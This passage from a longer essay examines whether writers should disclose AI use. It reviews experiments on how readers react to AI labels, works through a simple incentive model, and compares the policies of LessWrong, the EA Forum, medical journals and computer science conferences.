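*Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty for disclosing AI use didn't differ significantly by the writer's race or gender. Its 1,970 participants saw the same human-written news article with different author photos and biographies. The author appeared to be Asian, Black or White, and a man, a woman or non-binary. For half of the combinations, the article carried a note that it "was created with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools". The note lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, far less than the roughly one point that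 John lost for his apology.

This finding is reassuring, but it comes from one article, and about a fifth of the participants couldn't correctly recall whether there had been a note. It also leaves out the writers who have most to gain from AI. Nakano and colleagues suggest that readers might sympathise with a non-native speaker who explains that she used a model to get the language right. They didn't test this, although the milder reaction to translated apologies is consistent with it.

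Programs that rate writing can treat authors less evenly. Cheong and colleagues gave the same article to two small models. One favoured Black authors and the other favoured women, but these preferences largely disappeared when the article carried the AI note, so the favoured authors lost the most by disclosing AI use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no penalty when researchers disclosed AI assistance with their scientific papers to AI reviewers. But some of the reviewers marked a paper down if an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did if AI had done all the work.

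## The case for and against requiring disclosure

Readers usually think less of writers who disclose AI use, so a rule requiring disclosure needs a good reason. Readers are more likely than writers to think disclosure is necessary. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 Americans to imagine being either the reader or the writer in a case of writing with AI, and to say whether disclosure was necessary. The odds of saying yes were 79.7% lower for those who imagined being the writer. For example, if 70% of readers thought disclosure was necessary in some case, only about 32% of writers would.

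Readers saw more need for disclosure than writers did when the writer had given the model little guidance. When the writer had a clear plan and steered the model towards it, readers saw less need and writers saw slightly more, so the two groups nearly agreed. Both saw more need when the writer had used the model's words with few changes, or couldn't have written anything similar alone. The writer's effort made no detectable difference. Each person gave only one yes-or-no answer about an invented case, but the result suggests that people who want disclosure aren't mainly concerned with how hard the writer worked.

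### Ingredients and freedom of thought

Readers may want a choice about what to read. A commenter on the EA Forum's *LLM-use policy* (2026), which sets rules for a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, compared AI labels to the ingredient list on a food packet. The commenter said that labels needn't imply AI text is bad, and that people who expect it to be better could seek it out.

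Someone uneasy about comparing AI disclosure to ingredient lists on food made two arguments against the comparison. First, we need ingredient lists because we can't see what is in food, but we can read a text and judge it for ourselves. Second, requiring disclosure is "an inappropriate form of thought policing", because people should be free to think with whatever aids they like and should take responsibility for the words they share. Readers will stop listening to them if the words are garbage.

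The first argument doesn't account for the reader's time. A neighbour can judge Ruth's page only by reading it, which takes the two minutes that a label might have saved. Judging a text on its merits also works only for what readers can check, and the neighbour can't tell from the page whether anybody counted the passengers. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) warns that a model can make a post more credible by adding material that nobody has verified, since readers can't tell where it came from.

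The strength of the second argument depends on what the rule covers. If Ruth talked her case through with a chatbot and then wrote the page herself, making her disclose the conversation would be a bit like making her list the friends she had consulted, because she would be reporting on her thinking. But if a model composed the sentences, a label describes the text she published and leaves her free to think however she likes.

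Another commenter in the thread drew the line in the same place, wanting no caveat for brainstorming, research or structure, but a notice at the top if a model wrote half of the words. A critic objected that this rule would label the wrong people, because a writer who restates a model's false findings in her own words would need no notice, while one who checks everything but has the model draft the text would need one. The reply was that readers can spot bad research and vote it down, but can't tell whose words they are reading, and that "genuine unfiltered human interaction" was half of the forum's value.

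The critic is right if disclosure is meant to warn readers about errors, since a rule about wording is a poor test of accuracy, but the other commenter is right if it is meant to tell people whom they are talking to. Many arguments about disclosure are never settled because the two sides assume different purposes.

### What an unlabelled page implies

Unlabelled AI text can also mislead readers about what the writer believes. LessWrong defends its labelling policy by comparing AI text to plagiarism, which is wrong partly because it steals credit and partly because it misinforms readers about the plagiarist's views.

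Opponents reply that it is enough for writers to take responsibility for their text. *AI disclosure?*, a blog post, says that whether someone wrote with AI may be nobody else's business. The blogger takes a text at face value because anyone who puts their name to it is accountable for it. An EA Forum commenter said that junior researchers already write up the spoken ideas of busy senior ones, and asked why ghostwriting by AI should deserve more attention.

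Holding a writer responsible establishes whom to blame, but often too late to help the reader. If the passenger figure on Ruth's page is wrong, the council can hold her responsible only after it has planned the route around that figure. Being able to write to her doesn't help a neighbour who never does. The argument is stronger when responsibility makes writers careful before they publish. If Ruth has checked every sentence and would defend each one, a label corrects only her readers' belief that she chose the words. That belief still matters a little, because readers infer a writer's confidence and mood from her wording. People who want AI use disclosed can consistently want ghostwriters disclosed too, as one person in the thread did.

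### Whether labels help readers discount claims

There is only weak evidence for another hoped-for benefit of disclosure, that readers will lower their confidence in claims nobody has checked. Gallegos and colleagues found that policy arguments were just as persuasive with an AI label. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI-generated images made readers less likely to believe political news posts even when the posts were true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a test of an AI label on text with a random sample of British adults. The label reduced the text's perceived accuracy but had few broader effects.

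*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) explains that this might happen because a source label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category". Ruth's page with two weeks of passenger counts falls into the same category as the page she posted without reading, so a neighbour who marks both down by the same amount will be too hard on the page with the counts and too easy on the unread one.

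A label could still be useful if it led people to check sources. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), people reading news articles could spend a token to see an article's source. They did so for 31% of articles without a label, 42% with a one-line AI label and 46% with a detailed one. But everyone read the unlabelled articles first, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the tokens. In interviews, readers mentioned curiosity about the topic more often than distrust as a reason for checking.

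### Trust in unlabelled text

A disclosure rule may benefit even readers who never see a label, if it lets them assume that a person wrote what they are reading. That assumption is a shared good, and each writer who passes off AI text as her own benefits from it while slightly weakening it for everyone else. SocArXiv, an archive of social science papers, uses the phrase "epistemic commons" in its *AI Policy* (2026) for what it wants to protect.

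However, a disclosure rule that only some people obey can make matters worse, because readers start to treat a missing label as a guarantee of authenticity. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. For two thirds of the participants, three of the six AI images carried a label. Labels reduced belief that the pictured events were real by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also increased belief in the unlabelled images, by about a fifth as much. The experiments with 11,044 people also found that labelling only some media made the rest seem more authentic.

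These experiments used images, so the figures may not carry over to text. But the mechanism plausibly applies to text too, in which case a writer who breaks a disclosure rule avoids the penalty for disclosing and also gains credibility because others disclosed.

### Who pays for prejudgement

Some writers object that a label leads readers to dismiss their work before reading it. An EA Forum commenter felt that a compulsory notice at the top signals "this is kind of bad", and worried that people would choose a worse way of working just to avoid it. The policy's author admitted wanting to discourage AI drafting slightly, but expected few posts to get worse as a result.

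A label meant to help readers choose works by letting them prejudge the text, so prejudgment can't be a complete objection to disclosure. But it does mean that a disclosure rule penalizes AI use as well as informing readers. That penalty is easy to defend when writers haven't read the text they publish, but not when they have checked it carefully.

Requiring disclosure also disadvantages some writers more than others. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) reverse some of their earlier support for a compulsory rule. If reviewers learn that a model polished a paper, they may guess that English is the author's second language, and other research has found bias against such authors. Hosseini and colleagues limit their case to improving existing text, excluding text that a model wrote from scratch.

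*AI disclosure?* adds that skilled writers can edit away the signs of AI, so readers mostly catch the less skilled. Its author uses AI as an aid for ADHD and talks about it openly. After talks, people have said that they can't risk doing the same, and experienced academics have admitted to using AI often without ever declaring it. A reader who had studied second-language writing replied that the post used non-native writers as a prop to promote AI, and that students deserve to learn to write both with and without it. The point about teaching is fair, but it doesn't help someone who has to submit a paper next week.

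A better reply is to exempt translation and language correction from the rule. Writers who need more help would still face the penalty, but a specific disclosure could sometimes protect them. Another EA Forum commenter pointed out that people who notice unexplained AI wording naturally assume the text is spam, which is a shame if the writer only wanted a translation.

### Notices that say too little

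Even an honest disclosure may be useless. Hosseini and colleagues expect most authors to write something like "ChatGPT was used to assist writing this manuscript", which doesn't show a reviewer which parts need more care. A disclosure precise enough to help would have to list the affected passages and the prompts, and few people will keep such records while they write. They also compare AI to word processors and post offices, which researchers depend on but don't acknowledge.

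*How Transparent Should I Be About AI?* (Navaroli, 2026), a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, gives a full account of how Navaroli used AI to write it. It reports that Google's AI agreed with a false memory of Navaroli's, autocomplete helped with the spelling of "chagrin", and ChatGPT supplied synonyms for "cringe". Navaroli sums this up as using AI as "a nimble thesaurus and fancy spellchecker". The column is fun to read once, but if every article came with a disclosure of a few hundred words, readers would soon skip the disclosures, including the few that mattered. Navaroli agrees that most should be shorter, and suggests icons that link to a detailed policy.

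Noise is therefore a good argument against requiring writers to disclose everything, but a much weaker one against requiring a one-sentence disclosure when a model wrote most of the text. Hosseini and colleagues go too far when they call a compulsory rule superfluous because nobody can reliably police it. Journals ask authors to declare payments from drug companies even though they can't easily detect hidden ones. But because such rules rely on honesty, the consequences of disclosing must be bearable. Times Higher Education warns that when teachers mark down students who admit to using AI, "we risk punishing honesty, rewarding deception".

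### A small model of the incentives

Suppose that readers who knew how a text was made would value unaided writing at 10, AI text that someone had supervised closely at 8, and AI output that nobody had read at 2. If the only label is "AI", and the two kinds of AI text are equally common, readers can't tell them apart and will value each at the average:

(8 + 2) / 2 = 5

A careful writer who uses the label loses 3 points because careless writers use it too. If she keeps quiet, readers take her page for unaided writing and value it at 10. If someone exposes her, she gets 0. With a chance q of exposure, silence earns her

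10 × (1 − q)

on average. This is more than 5 unless the chance of exposure exceeds one half.

Now suppose writers can label AI text as supervised. If readers can trust the label, it earns the writer 8, and a careful writer does better to use it than to stay silent once the chance of exposure exceeds one fifth. But careless writers can use the label too. They have a strong incentive to, because an honest "unread" label would earn them 2, and a detector might expose undisclosed AI use but can't show whether the writer read the text.

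| Label open to a careful AI user | Value | Silence pays unless the chance of exposure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 5 | 50% |
| "Supervised", used truthfully | 8 | 20% |
| "Supervised", also claimed by half of the careless writers | 6 | 40% |
| "Supervised", also claimed by all of them | 5 | 50% |

Writers can make a false claim about their AI use without quite lying. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) notes that phrases like "substantial AI assistance" have no precise boundaries. It describes authors who can feel that they "substantially revised everything" because they compare themselves with someone who accepts everything ChatGPT suggests, rather than with someone who writes alone.

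The label will stay honest only if somebody questions the people who use it. Suppose one false claim in five is caught, perhaps because a reader asks about the third paragraph and the writer has never seen it. A false claim then gets the writer 6.4 points on average, before any punishment. For an honest "unread" label to be the better choice, the punishment would have to be more than 22 points, over twice the value of an excellent piece. Losing an account might be that bad for a forum regular, but it would hardly matter to someone who had joined that morning.

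Silent users also reduce the value of unlabelled text. If a share m of unlabelled pages are secretly AI text, half supervised and half unread, a reader who knows this should value an unlabelled page at

10 × (1 − m) + 5 × m = 10 − 5m

When m is 40%, readers who adjust for hidden AI use value an unlabelled page at 8. Staying silent then benefits AI users only if the chance of exposure is below 37.5%, so the adjustment partly reduces the temptation to do so. But people who wrote without AI also lose 2 points each because of what others did. Zhu and Molnar's work on everyday messages suggests that readers are slow to adjust. If they go on valuing unlabelled pages at 10, silent users keep their whole advantage and readers trust those pages too much.

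The numbers are only illustrative, and many measured penalties are much smaller than a fall from 10 to 5. If careful writers still earned 9 after disclosing AI use, they would do better to disclose once the chance of exposure passed 10%. Making readers less hostile to supervised AI text could therefore encourage honesty as much as catching more writers who hide their AI use.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, analyse a fuller version in which creators on a platform can avoid AI, use it openly or hide it. Leaving out the platform's commission and the cost of production, which are the same for both kinds of AI user, the payoffs are

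disclose: f × v

hide: β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v

where v is the quality of the AI content, f is the fraction of that value viewers grant to labelled AI content, β is the chance of detection, k is a further discount for having hidden it, and p is the platform's penalty. Setting v to 10, f to a half, and k and p to zero gives the choice between silence and a single "AI" label above.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform should require disclosure only when AI content is valuable but not dominant, and saves creators a substantial but not overwhelming amount of work. As AI improves, the platform's most profitable penalty for hiding AI use eventually falls to zero. Requiring disclosure leaves creators as a group worse off, even when the platform gains.

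The model gives reason not to assume that platforms will enforce disclosure for their readers' sake, but it doesn't show that readers would be better off without a rule. It assumes that viewers give hidden AI content its full value whenever it escapes detection, however common such content becomes. That leaves out the damage to trust in unlabelled text, which is probably the best reason to have a rule. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists two influences that the model also omits: the credit a writer may get for honesty, and how many other writers disclose.

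### Designing a label

A yes-or-no label not only groups careful writers with careless ones but can also mislead readers. According to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), readers who see "AI-generated" on a headline assume that no human was involved. Graded labels can correct this, and some proposals use many grades. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) suggests describing a text with a code such as F4, G4, E2, I4, C2, T2, where F4 means that AI restructured the whole text and E2 means that a person partly reviewed it. Software can expand the code into sentences for readers who need them.

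Simpler scales of human involvement often combine factors that can vary independently. For a survey on disclosure, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) defines high human involvement as both supplying most of the contribution and supervising the AI closely. The scale therefore has no category for a writer who checks every line of a draft written mostly by the model.

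More detailed disclosure can also do the writer more harm. In the news study, a one-line label barely changed trust, while a detailed one reduced trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but not in political articles. Readers said they would subscribe to the outlet after 50% of sessions without labels, 44% with one-line labels and 28% with detailed ones. The final sample had only 34 people, so the overall drop in subscriptions could be due to chance. Yet 22 of them preferred the detailed label, which listed the steps where AI had helped, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

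The researchers had excluded another six people who did not notice or read a label, even though the instructions were to read it. Some participants compared long labels to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, fears that such labels give an illusion of transparency while readers scroll past. Many participants suggested a short label that opens to show more. This seems the best compromise, because it takes hurried readers only a second and still lets suspicious readers find out what the writer did.

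Where the label goes should depend on its purpose. On the EA Forum, one person wanted authors to be free to put it at the bottom with the acknowledgements, because an essay's first line should draw readers in. The policy's author replied that readers who learn halfway through that a model wrote the text have already wasted their time. Writers can address both concerns by announcing AI drafting at the top and mentioning AI proofreading at the bottom, or not at all. For research papers, Hosseini and colleagues propose a checkbox for uses such as grammar checking, which would become visible only after publication so that it couldn't prejudice reviewers.

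The EA Forum now scans posts and applies labels such as "Mostly AI-written", while authors may still explain how they used AI. This is a sensible division of labour if the detector is good enough. The platform has less reason than the author to misreport AI use, but its software can analyse only the wording, whereas the author knows how the text was written. In terms of the model, automatic labels make it riskier for authors not to disclose AI use, but they don't show who supervised the text.

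Readers learn more from labels on individual passages than from one label on the whole text, provided the human and AI passages are separate. LessWrong puts AI-written text in blocks that name the model, so readers can tell which "I was surprised" is the author's. This would work for a model's summary of the bus timetable printed beside Ruth's own piece, but not for version D, where every sentence combines her points with the model's wording. A LessWrong commenter said that good writing with AI almost never divides into human and AI blocks. Readers also have to notice the marking. Although the blocks use a different font, one person at first thought that only the paragraph bearing the model's name was AI-generated.

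Another LessWrong commenter proposed marking the human passages instead, arguing that AI help will become the default and that people would rather opt in to a mark of approval than label themselves for punishment. This reverses the incentive in the model, because once readers stop assuming that unlabelled text is human, AI users gain nothing by staying silent, and the people with the most to gain from a label are those who can use it truthfully.

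Unfortunately, people can also falsely certify AI text as human-written. Nakano and colleagues found that some readers thought more highly of an author after being told that a text was entirely human-written. One called the author of a report "very intelligent, capable, and sincere", though a model had written it. An unverified certificate can therefore raise readers' opinion of AI text too, but a false claim of authorship is at least easier to condemn than silence about AI use.

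### Different duties for different kinds of writing

*The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work* (2026) bases the duty to disclose on two conditions: that someone else asked for the work, and that the writer gets money, a grade or a professional judgement in return. If neither applies, she may use AI without disclosing it. If one applies, she should disclose it when she presents the work. If both apply, she should disclose it before the other side commits to anything. So if the news site offers to pay Ruth for a column, she should tell the editor how she plans to write it before they agree on the job.

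The rule about timing is good, but money and requests are poor measures of what a reader has at stake. Both tests would let someone use AI to write an unprompted love poem without disclosing it, yet the same essay says that a poem someone wrote and a poem someone ordered from a machine don't mean the same thing.

In personal messages, disclosure is often not enough. In February 2023, a college at Vanderbilt University sent a message about the fatal shootings at Michigan State University, with a line crediting ChatGPT. *Disclosing the use of ChatGPT in your writing* (2023) recounts that the college had to apologise. The credit was honest, but grieving people could see from it that the message lacked the personal effort they might have wanted. Senders of such messages have a duty to find some words of their own, however clumsy, or to say that a model only translated them. Routine messages,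 such as a text about a cancelled bus, don't need a disclosure.

People read an opinion piece to learn what its writer thinks, so they should know when a model supplied the reasons or most of the wording. Ruth could write, "I counted the passengers myself. An AI model drafted this from my notes, and I checked every line." That takes a few seconds to read and is far more useful than "AI-assisted". A sceptical neighbour could also ask her about the details.

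Reference text, such as a timetable or a software manual, needs a different statement. Its readers want to know who checked it, when, and where to report a mistake. Whether a model drafted it matters mainly if nobody has checked it. Participants in the news study saw an address for reporting errors as a step towards accountability, and it would be just as useful for errors in text written by a person.

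**Fiction** divides readers more. *The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work* borrows Francis Bacon's comparison of testimony to a longbow, which depends on the archer's strength, and argument to a crossbow, which hits equally hard whoever fires it. The essay likens literary prose to the longbow, because a novel's sentences may be what makes it worth reading. Many readers may disagree, since Todasco and Cesare found no reliable effect of an AI byline on enjoyment of very short stories. But readers who do care can't tell from reading a book whether AI was used, and by then they have paid for it. A line in the shop's description would let them decide before buying, and other readers could ignore it.

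## Disclosure rules on forums and in research publishing

Two discussion forums and most scientific journals now have rules about AI, so there is some record of what writers do when asked how they wrote a text. The forums mainly want to know who chose the words, because their readers come partly to talk to each other. Research venues are starting to care more about who did the science.

### LessWrong's marked blocks

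Under its 2025 policy, LessWrong did not let first-time writers use any AI text. Established users could write with a model's help if they added significant value to its output and vouched for everything they posted. As a rough guideline, they were supposed to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant".

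For a 500-word page like Ruth's, the guideline comes to ten minutes, which is enough to read it twice and make some real changes. Moderators couldn't see how long she had spent or whether she had checked her facts, but they could see her style, and models wrote in the forbidden style unless told not to. The style condition therefore made the policy what LessWrong later called "a de-facto ban on LLM use". Moderators enforced it mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones, whose posts usually went live without review. It also favoured people who hid their AI use well, since, as one commenter noted, anyone could tell the model not to write like a model.

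In March 2026 the site began requiring users to put AI output in a post inside a marked block that names the model. The rule defines what counts as AI output.

| How the text came about | AI output? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote all of it | Yes |
| A model wrote it, and a person then edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it, and a model then edited it substantially | Yes |
| A person wrote it, and a model then edited it lightly | No |
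| A person wrote it, using facts, arguments or examples found with a model's help | No |
| Computer code | No |

Under this rule, text that a model drafted needs a block however much a person revises it, so version D of Ruth's page needs one even after half an hour of her edits. If a person wrote the first draft, a block is required only once a model has substantially changed it, and the moderators define "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it."

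Someone who types every word can still break the rule by borrowing a model's language. One user called this unworkable because anyone who discusses a topic with a model may learn the best term for something from it. The moderators replied that they meant whole phrases, not single terms, and encouraged people to talk to models while writing. They also did not object to users asking a model for suggestions and then making every change by hand.

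As one moderator said, the new rules forbid very little that the old ones allowed, but many established users had been ignoring the old rules without consequences. The site now automatically rejects their posts too if the text outside the blocks scores above a threshold on its AI-text detector, and the moderators have lowered that threshold. A newcomer's first post probably won't be approved if it is largely AI output, even if that output is in the blocks.

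The 2025 rules for AI agents, programs that can post by themselves, still apply. An agent needs a human collaborator who puts in substantial effort and vouches for the result. The only exception is an agent with little-known information that it believes would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

### What the moderators disagree about

The March announcement relies on the argument that AI-generated text isn't the poster's testimony. One moderator, who called their view "somewhat-dissenting", agreed with the conclusion for a different reason. They were less worried about false "I" statements than about a broken implied promise that each sentence is interesting and adds something to a wider conversation. Fact-checking doesn't address that objection, because a true sentence may still not be worth reading.

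The same moderator was more worried than the others about harm to the site's culture. They would advise people by default not to let models write for them, and would make the blocks look like quotations so that people skimming wouldn't mistake AI output for the author's own text. The moderator who defended the design opposed a large, obtrusive box because they thought it would discourage people from using the blocks, and from using AI in their posts at all, which would be bad for the site.

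The blocks are so unobtrusive that many readers missed them. One nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule before realising that its AI-generated passage was in a block. Another reads the site through a feed reader, which doesn't show the marking. An editor of Gwern.net reported trying a similar font change for editorial notes and often failing to notice it, even knowing what to look for. A small game tested whether people could tell the two fonts apart, and one player had to scan the whole text two or three times.

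The design's defender answered that anyone who wonders whether a passage is AI output can find out within five seconds. That is enough for a suspicious reader, but Zhu and Molnar found that people reading everyday messages rarely suspect AI use unless they've been told about it, and unsuspecting readers won't look for a marking they don't know exists.

### The EA Forum's two months of self-reporting

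In *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* (February 2026), Fairless urged the EA Forum to adopt strong disclosure norms. The post opened with a note that Claude and Grammarly had lightly copyedited it. In May, the Forum introduced a policy requiring a notice at the top of a post when a model had written large parts of it. Writers who used AI only for research, feedback or grammar didn't need one.

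The EA Forum moderators described this as a liberal option between banning AI text and leaving everything to readers' votes. They doubted votes would be enough because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas surrounded by repetition.

Self-reporting lasted less than two months and failed in two ways. Careful people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added notices they didn't need. One commenter thought the default warning box was scaring these people into adding them. People posting low-effort AI text began by saying they had substantially edited the post and endorsed it.

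Each kind of mistake makes the notices less useful. Suppose that out of 100 posts, a model wrote 20 and people wrote 80. If everybody follows the rule, a reader who wants to avoid AI text can skip the 20 posts with notices. If ten of the human writers add needless notices, she will also skip ten posts she wanted to read. Now suppose all 20 of the AI posters say they edited heavily, but only five did. A reader who would welcome well-supervised AI text will find the assurance true only a quarter of the time. These numbers are invented, as the Forum hasn't given any, but you would expect the second failure when a "supervised" label is so easy to claim.

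On 3 July 2026 the Forum stopped requiring notices and began to label posts automatically. It runs each post through the detector Pangram and assigns one of four results:

- no label
- "Partly AI-written"
- "Mostly AI-written"
- "~Entirely AI Written"

The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on the exact score, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors can see the label while drafting and can contact the moderators to dispute it. The Forum doesn't label comments or "quick takes", its short informal posts, but it would like people to disclose AI use in them.

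This change ended needless notices, since a writer who only had a model check her statistics now has nothing to declare. But readers can learn whether anyone checked the text only from the author's own explanation, and they have reason to be wary of such explanations after the false assurances given under the old policy.

### After the labels

Labels have not stopped AI text from using up readers' attention. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader of the EA Forum complains about 15 to 20 new posts a day, most with long, vague titles and many of them fully AI-generated. The automatic label appears on the post but not on the list of all posts, so the reader has to open a post to learn whether to skip it. The reader wants the Forum to delete fully AI-generated posts, or at least show the label on the list.

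Another user objected that nobody had explained what was wrong with the posts except that AI wrote them. This user, who works over 60 hours a week, also made Stafiniak's point that the alternative is often not posting at all. A third thought that votes already solve the problem, because a post that is hard to assess will get few votes, so few people will see it. That protects people who read only the front page, but somebody has to read the new posts to vote on them, and the person complaining was one of those who did.

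One commenter objected to unmarked AI posts on the EA Forum, apparently without noticing that the Forum marks them. The head of the team that runs the Forum pointed this out and doubted that a simple ban would work, citing a good post that a model had written up from two people's detailed spoken thoughts. The team instead moves poor posts off the front page case by case. In November 2026 the Forum still had the July version of its policy.

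Showing the label on the list of posts would be an easy improvement. Readers who mind AI text wouldn't have to open each post to check for the label, and other readers would lose nothing. The moderators have also considered going further, with a filter that hides AI-assisted posts from people who don't want them.

Other communities have chosen stricter rules. OpenStreetMap's *Reminder of AI and chatbot policy on the forum* says that any general moderator may delete AI-generated posts without notice, using Pangram to test them. The software project web-platform-tests lets people write code with models, but its *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* keeps AI text out of the main body of discussions. Contributors must label that text and put it in a collapsible section, much as LessWrong allowed in 2025.

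### Why journals don't accept AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which publishes recommendations for medical journals, says in *Use of AI by Authors* that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. In a passage reproduced in *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Springer likewise reasons that authors are accountable for their work and a language model can't effectively be held accountable.

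This reason applies however good the model is at science. A model that proved a famous theorem would still be ineligible, because no one could hold it to account if the proof failed. Hales and Gowers, the mathematicians who regard an AI as the legitimate author of a counterexample, use "author" to mean whoever made the discovery. Both uses are reasonable, but the journals' use is awkward when a model supplies the main idea of a paper. The byline still lists only people, and readers will credit them with the idea unless the paper says otherwise. Research therefore has a stronger reason for disclosure than most other kinds of writing.

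The ICMJE tells journals to require authors to disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper when they submit. Failing to disclose it may count as misconduct in some circumstances. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section the ICMJE added in January 2026, extends the duty to reviewers and editors and asks everyone to name the tool and its purpose.

Editors disagree about whether authors should have to disclose AI help with language. *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), lets editors exempt such help, as they would a spellchecker. It also warns that editors may struggle to tell whether an author edited a model's draft or had a model edit their own, which is the distinction LessWrong's definition depends on.

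The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and other medical journals, updated its guidance in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors should no longer use AI to generate references, opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments. Authors must disclose permitted uses in the acknowledgments. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) adds that authors remain responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit.

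The ban on opinion pieces is close to the line Willison draws for a personal blog. It also affects the kinds of article whose authors had disclosed AI use most often. In earlier JAMA Network submissions, the odds that authors disclosed it were 78% higher for opinion articles called Viewpoints, and 72% higher for letters, than for original research. Many of those authors may have used AI only in ways the new rule allows, since about two thirds of all disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language.

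Some preprint archives have gone beyond asking for disclosure. SocArXiv stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that this was partly to relieve moderators while the archive drafted a policy. At arXiv, which covers physics, computer science and other fields, some suspended authors must get work through peer review elsewhere, typically three times, before they can post freely again. CERN Courier reports that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible for a paper's content. Such penalties could matter far more to a working scientist than losing an account would to a new forum user.

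### What computer scientists want to know

Most rules require authors to disclose AI use but don't explain what a useful disclosure contains. Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure rules at 35 of the 65 leading computer science conferences it examined. Of those 35, 29 borrow closely from the policies of four professional societies. Those policies have changed little since 2023, and none specifies which details to include.

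Mohapatra and Pruthi then asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The respondents rated each task three times, once with no mention of how involved the author was, once with high involvement and once with low involvement.

| Task given to AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Generating artificial data sets | 4.02 |
| Proposing new hypotheses | 3.54 |
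| Translating a paper | 3.31 |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 |
| Drafting parts of a paper | about 2.95 |
| Finding relevant literature | 2.46 |

Editing a paper to make it more readable scored below 2.5, and writing tasks scored lowest as a group. This is almost the reverse of the forums' priorities. A forum reader may be happy for a model to do Ruth's research as long as she writes the post, while these researchers care much more about a model inventing data than describing it. The difference makes sense if people read papers mainly to learn about the world and forum posts partly to get to know the author.

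Involvement mattered nearly as much as the task. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a model of the form

rating = baseline + effect of the task + effect of involvement + the rater's own leaning + error

Compared with the version that didn't mention involvement, low involvement added 0.49 points and high involvement subtracted 0.44. This 0.93-point difference is close to the 1.08-point difference between proposing hypotheses and finding literature. A rule that requires disclosing only what the AI did, and not how closely anyone supervised it, therefore leaves out much of what these readers want to know.

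People who answer a survey about AI disclosure probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and opinions varied widely even among them. Other fields may also have different priorities.

### What authors tell them

The other half of the research compared these wishes with 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences. EMNLP, a language processing conference, let authors disclose AI use in the paper or on a submission checklist, and 40% of the papers it accepted in 2025 had a disclosure. ICLR, a machine learning conference, encouraged authors to disclose AI use in a separate section, and 64% of submissions for 2026 had a disclosure.

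Most disclosures left out what readers wanted most, a statement that the authors take responsibility for the work. In the survey, 71% of researchers expected this statement, but it was missing from 98% of the EMNLP disclosures and 77% of the ICLR ones. Nearly half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks the authors had *not* used AI for, the detail readers cared about least. Fewer than half of readers wanted to know which model the authors had used, although the ICMJE asks for it.

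Editing the paper appeared in 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures and 81.4% of the EMNLP ones, while generating artificial data appeared in only 2.1% and 2.5%. Authors who disclosed every use would produce a similar pattern, as Mohapatra and Pruthi recognise, because far more people use AI to polish their English than to generate data sets. To find out whether authors hide the more serious uses, someone would need to know how many papers contained AI-generated data and how many of those disclosed it.

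The most worrying finding is that 95 ICLR submissions contained the same disclosure, word for word. In it, the authors say that a model helped with grammar and phrasing, that they developed all the ideas, and that they take full responsibility. Shared authorship, which the researchers first suspected, wasn't the explanation, and Pangram classifies the statement as AI-generated. The statement includes every detail readers said they wanted. It may be accurate for some of the 95 papers, but readers have no reason to think the authors considered whether it was true.

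Mohapatra and Pruthi nevertheless recommend a standard disclosure template. Authors would list the tasks they used AI for and any important tasks they did without it, and explain how they checked the results. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that scored at least 3.5 in the survey, recommended between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional below that.

ICLR has adopted nearly the same template for 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section, and ICLR also asks for some of the information on the submission form. Authors must disclose 12 kinds of use, including help with hypotheses, proofs, interpreting results and translation. ICLR only recommends disclosing that a model drafted parts of the paper or made it more readable.

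Authors can copy a template as easily as the 95 copied their paragraph. The best protection against this is the blank where authors say how they checked the AI's work. One answer ICLR suggests is that two authors tested the code. An author who made that up would be telling a specific lie about named colleagues, which is harder to do casually than leaving in a stock sentence about responsibility.

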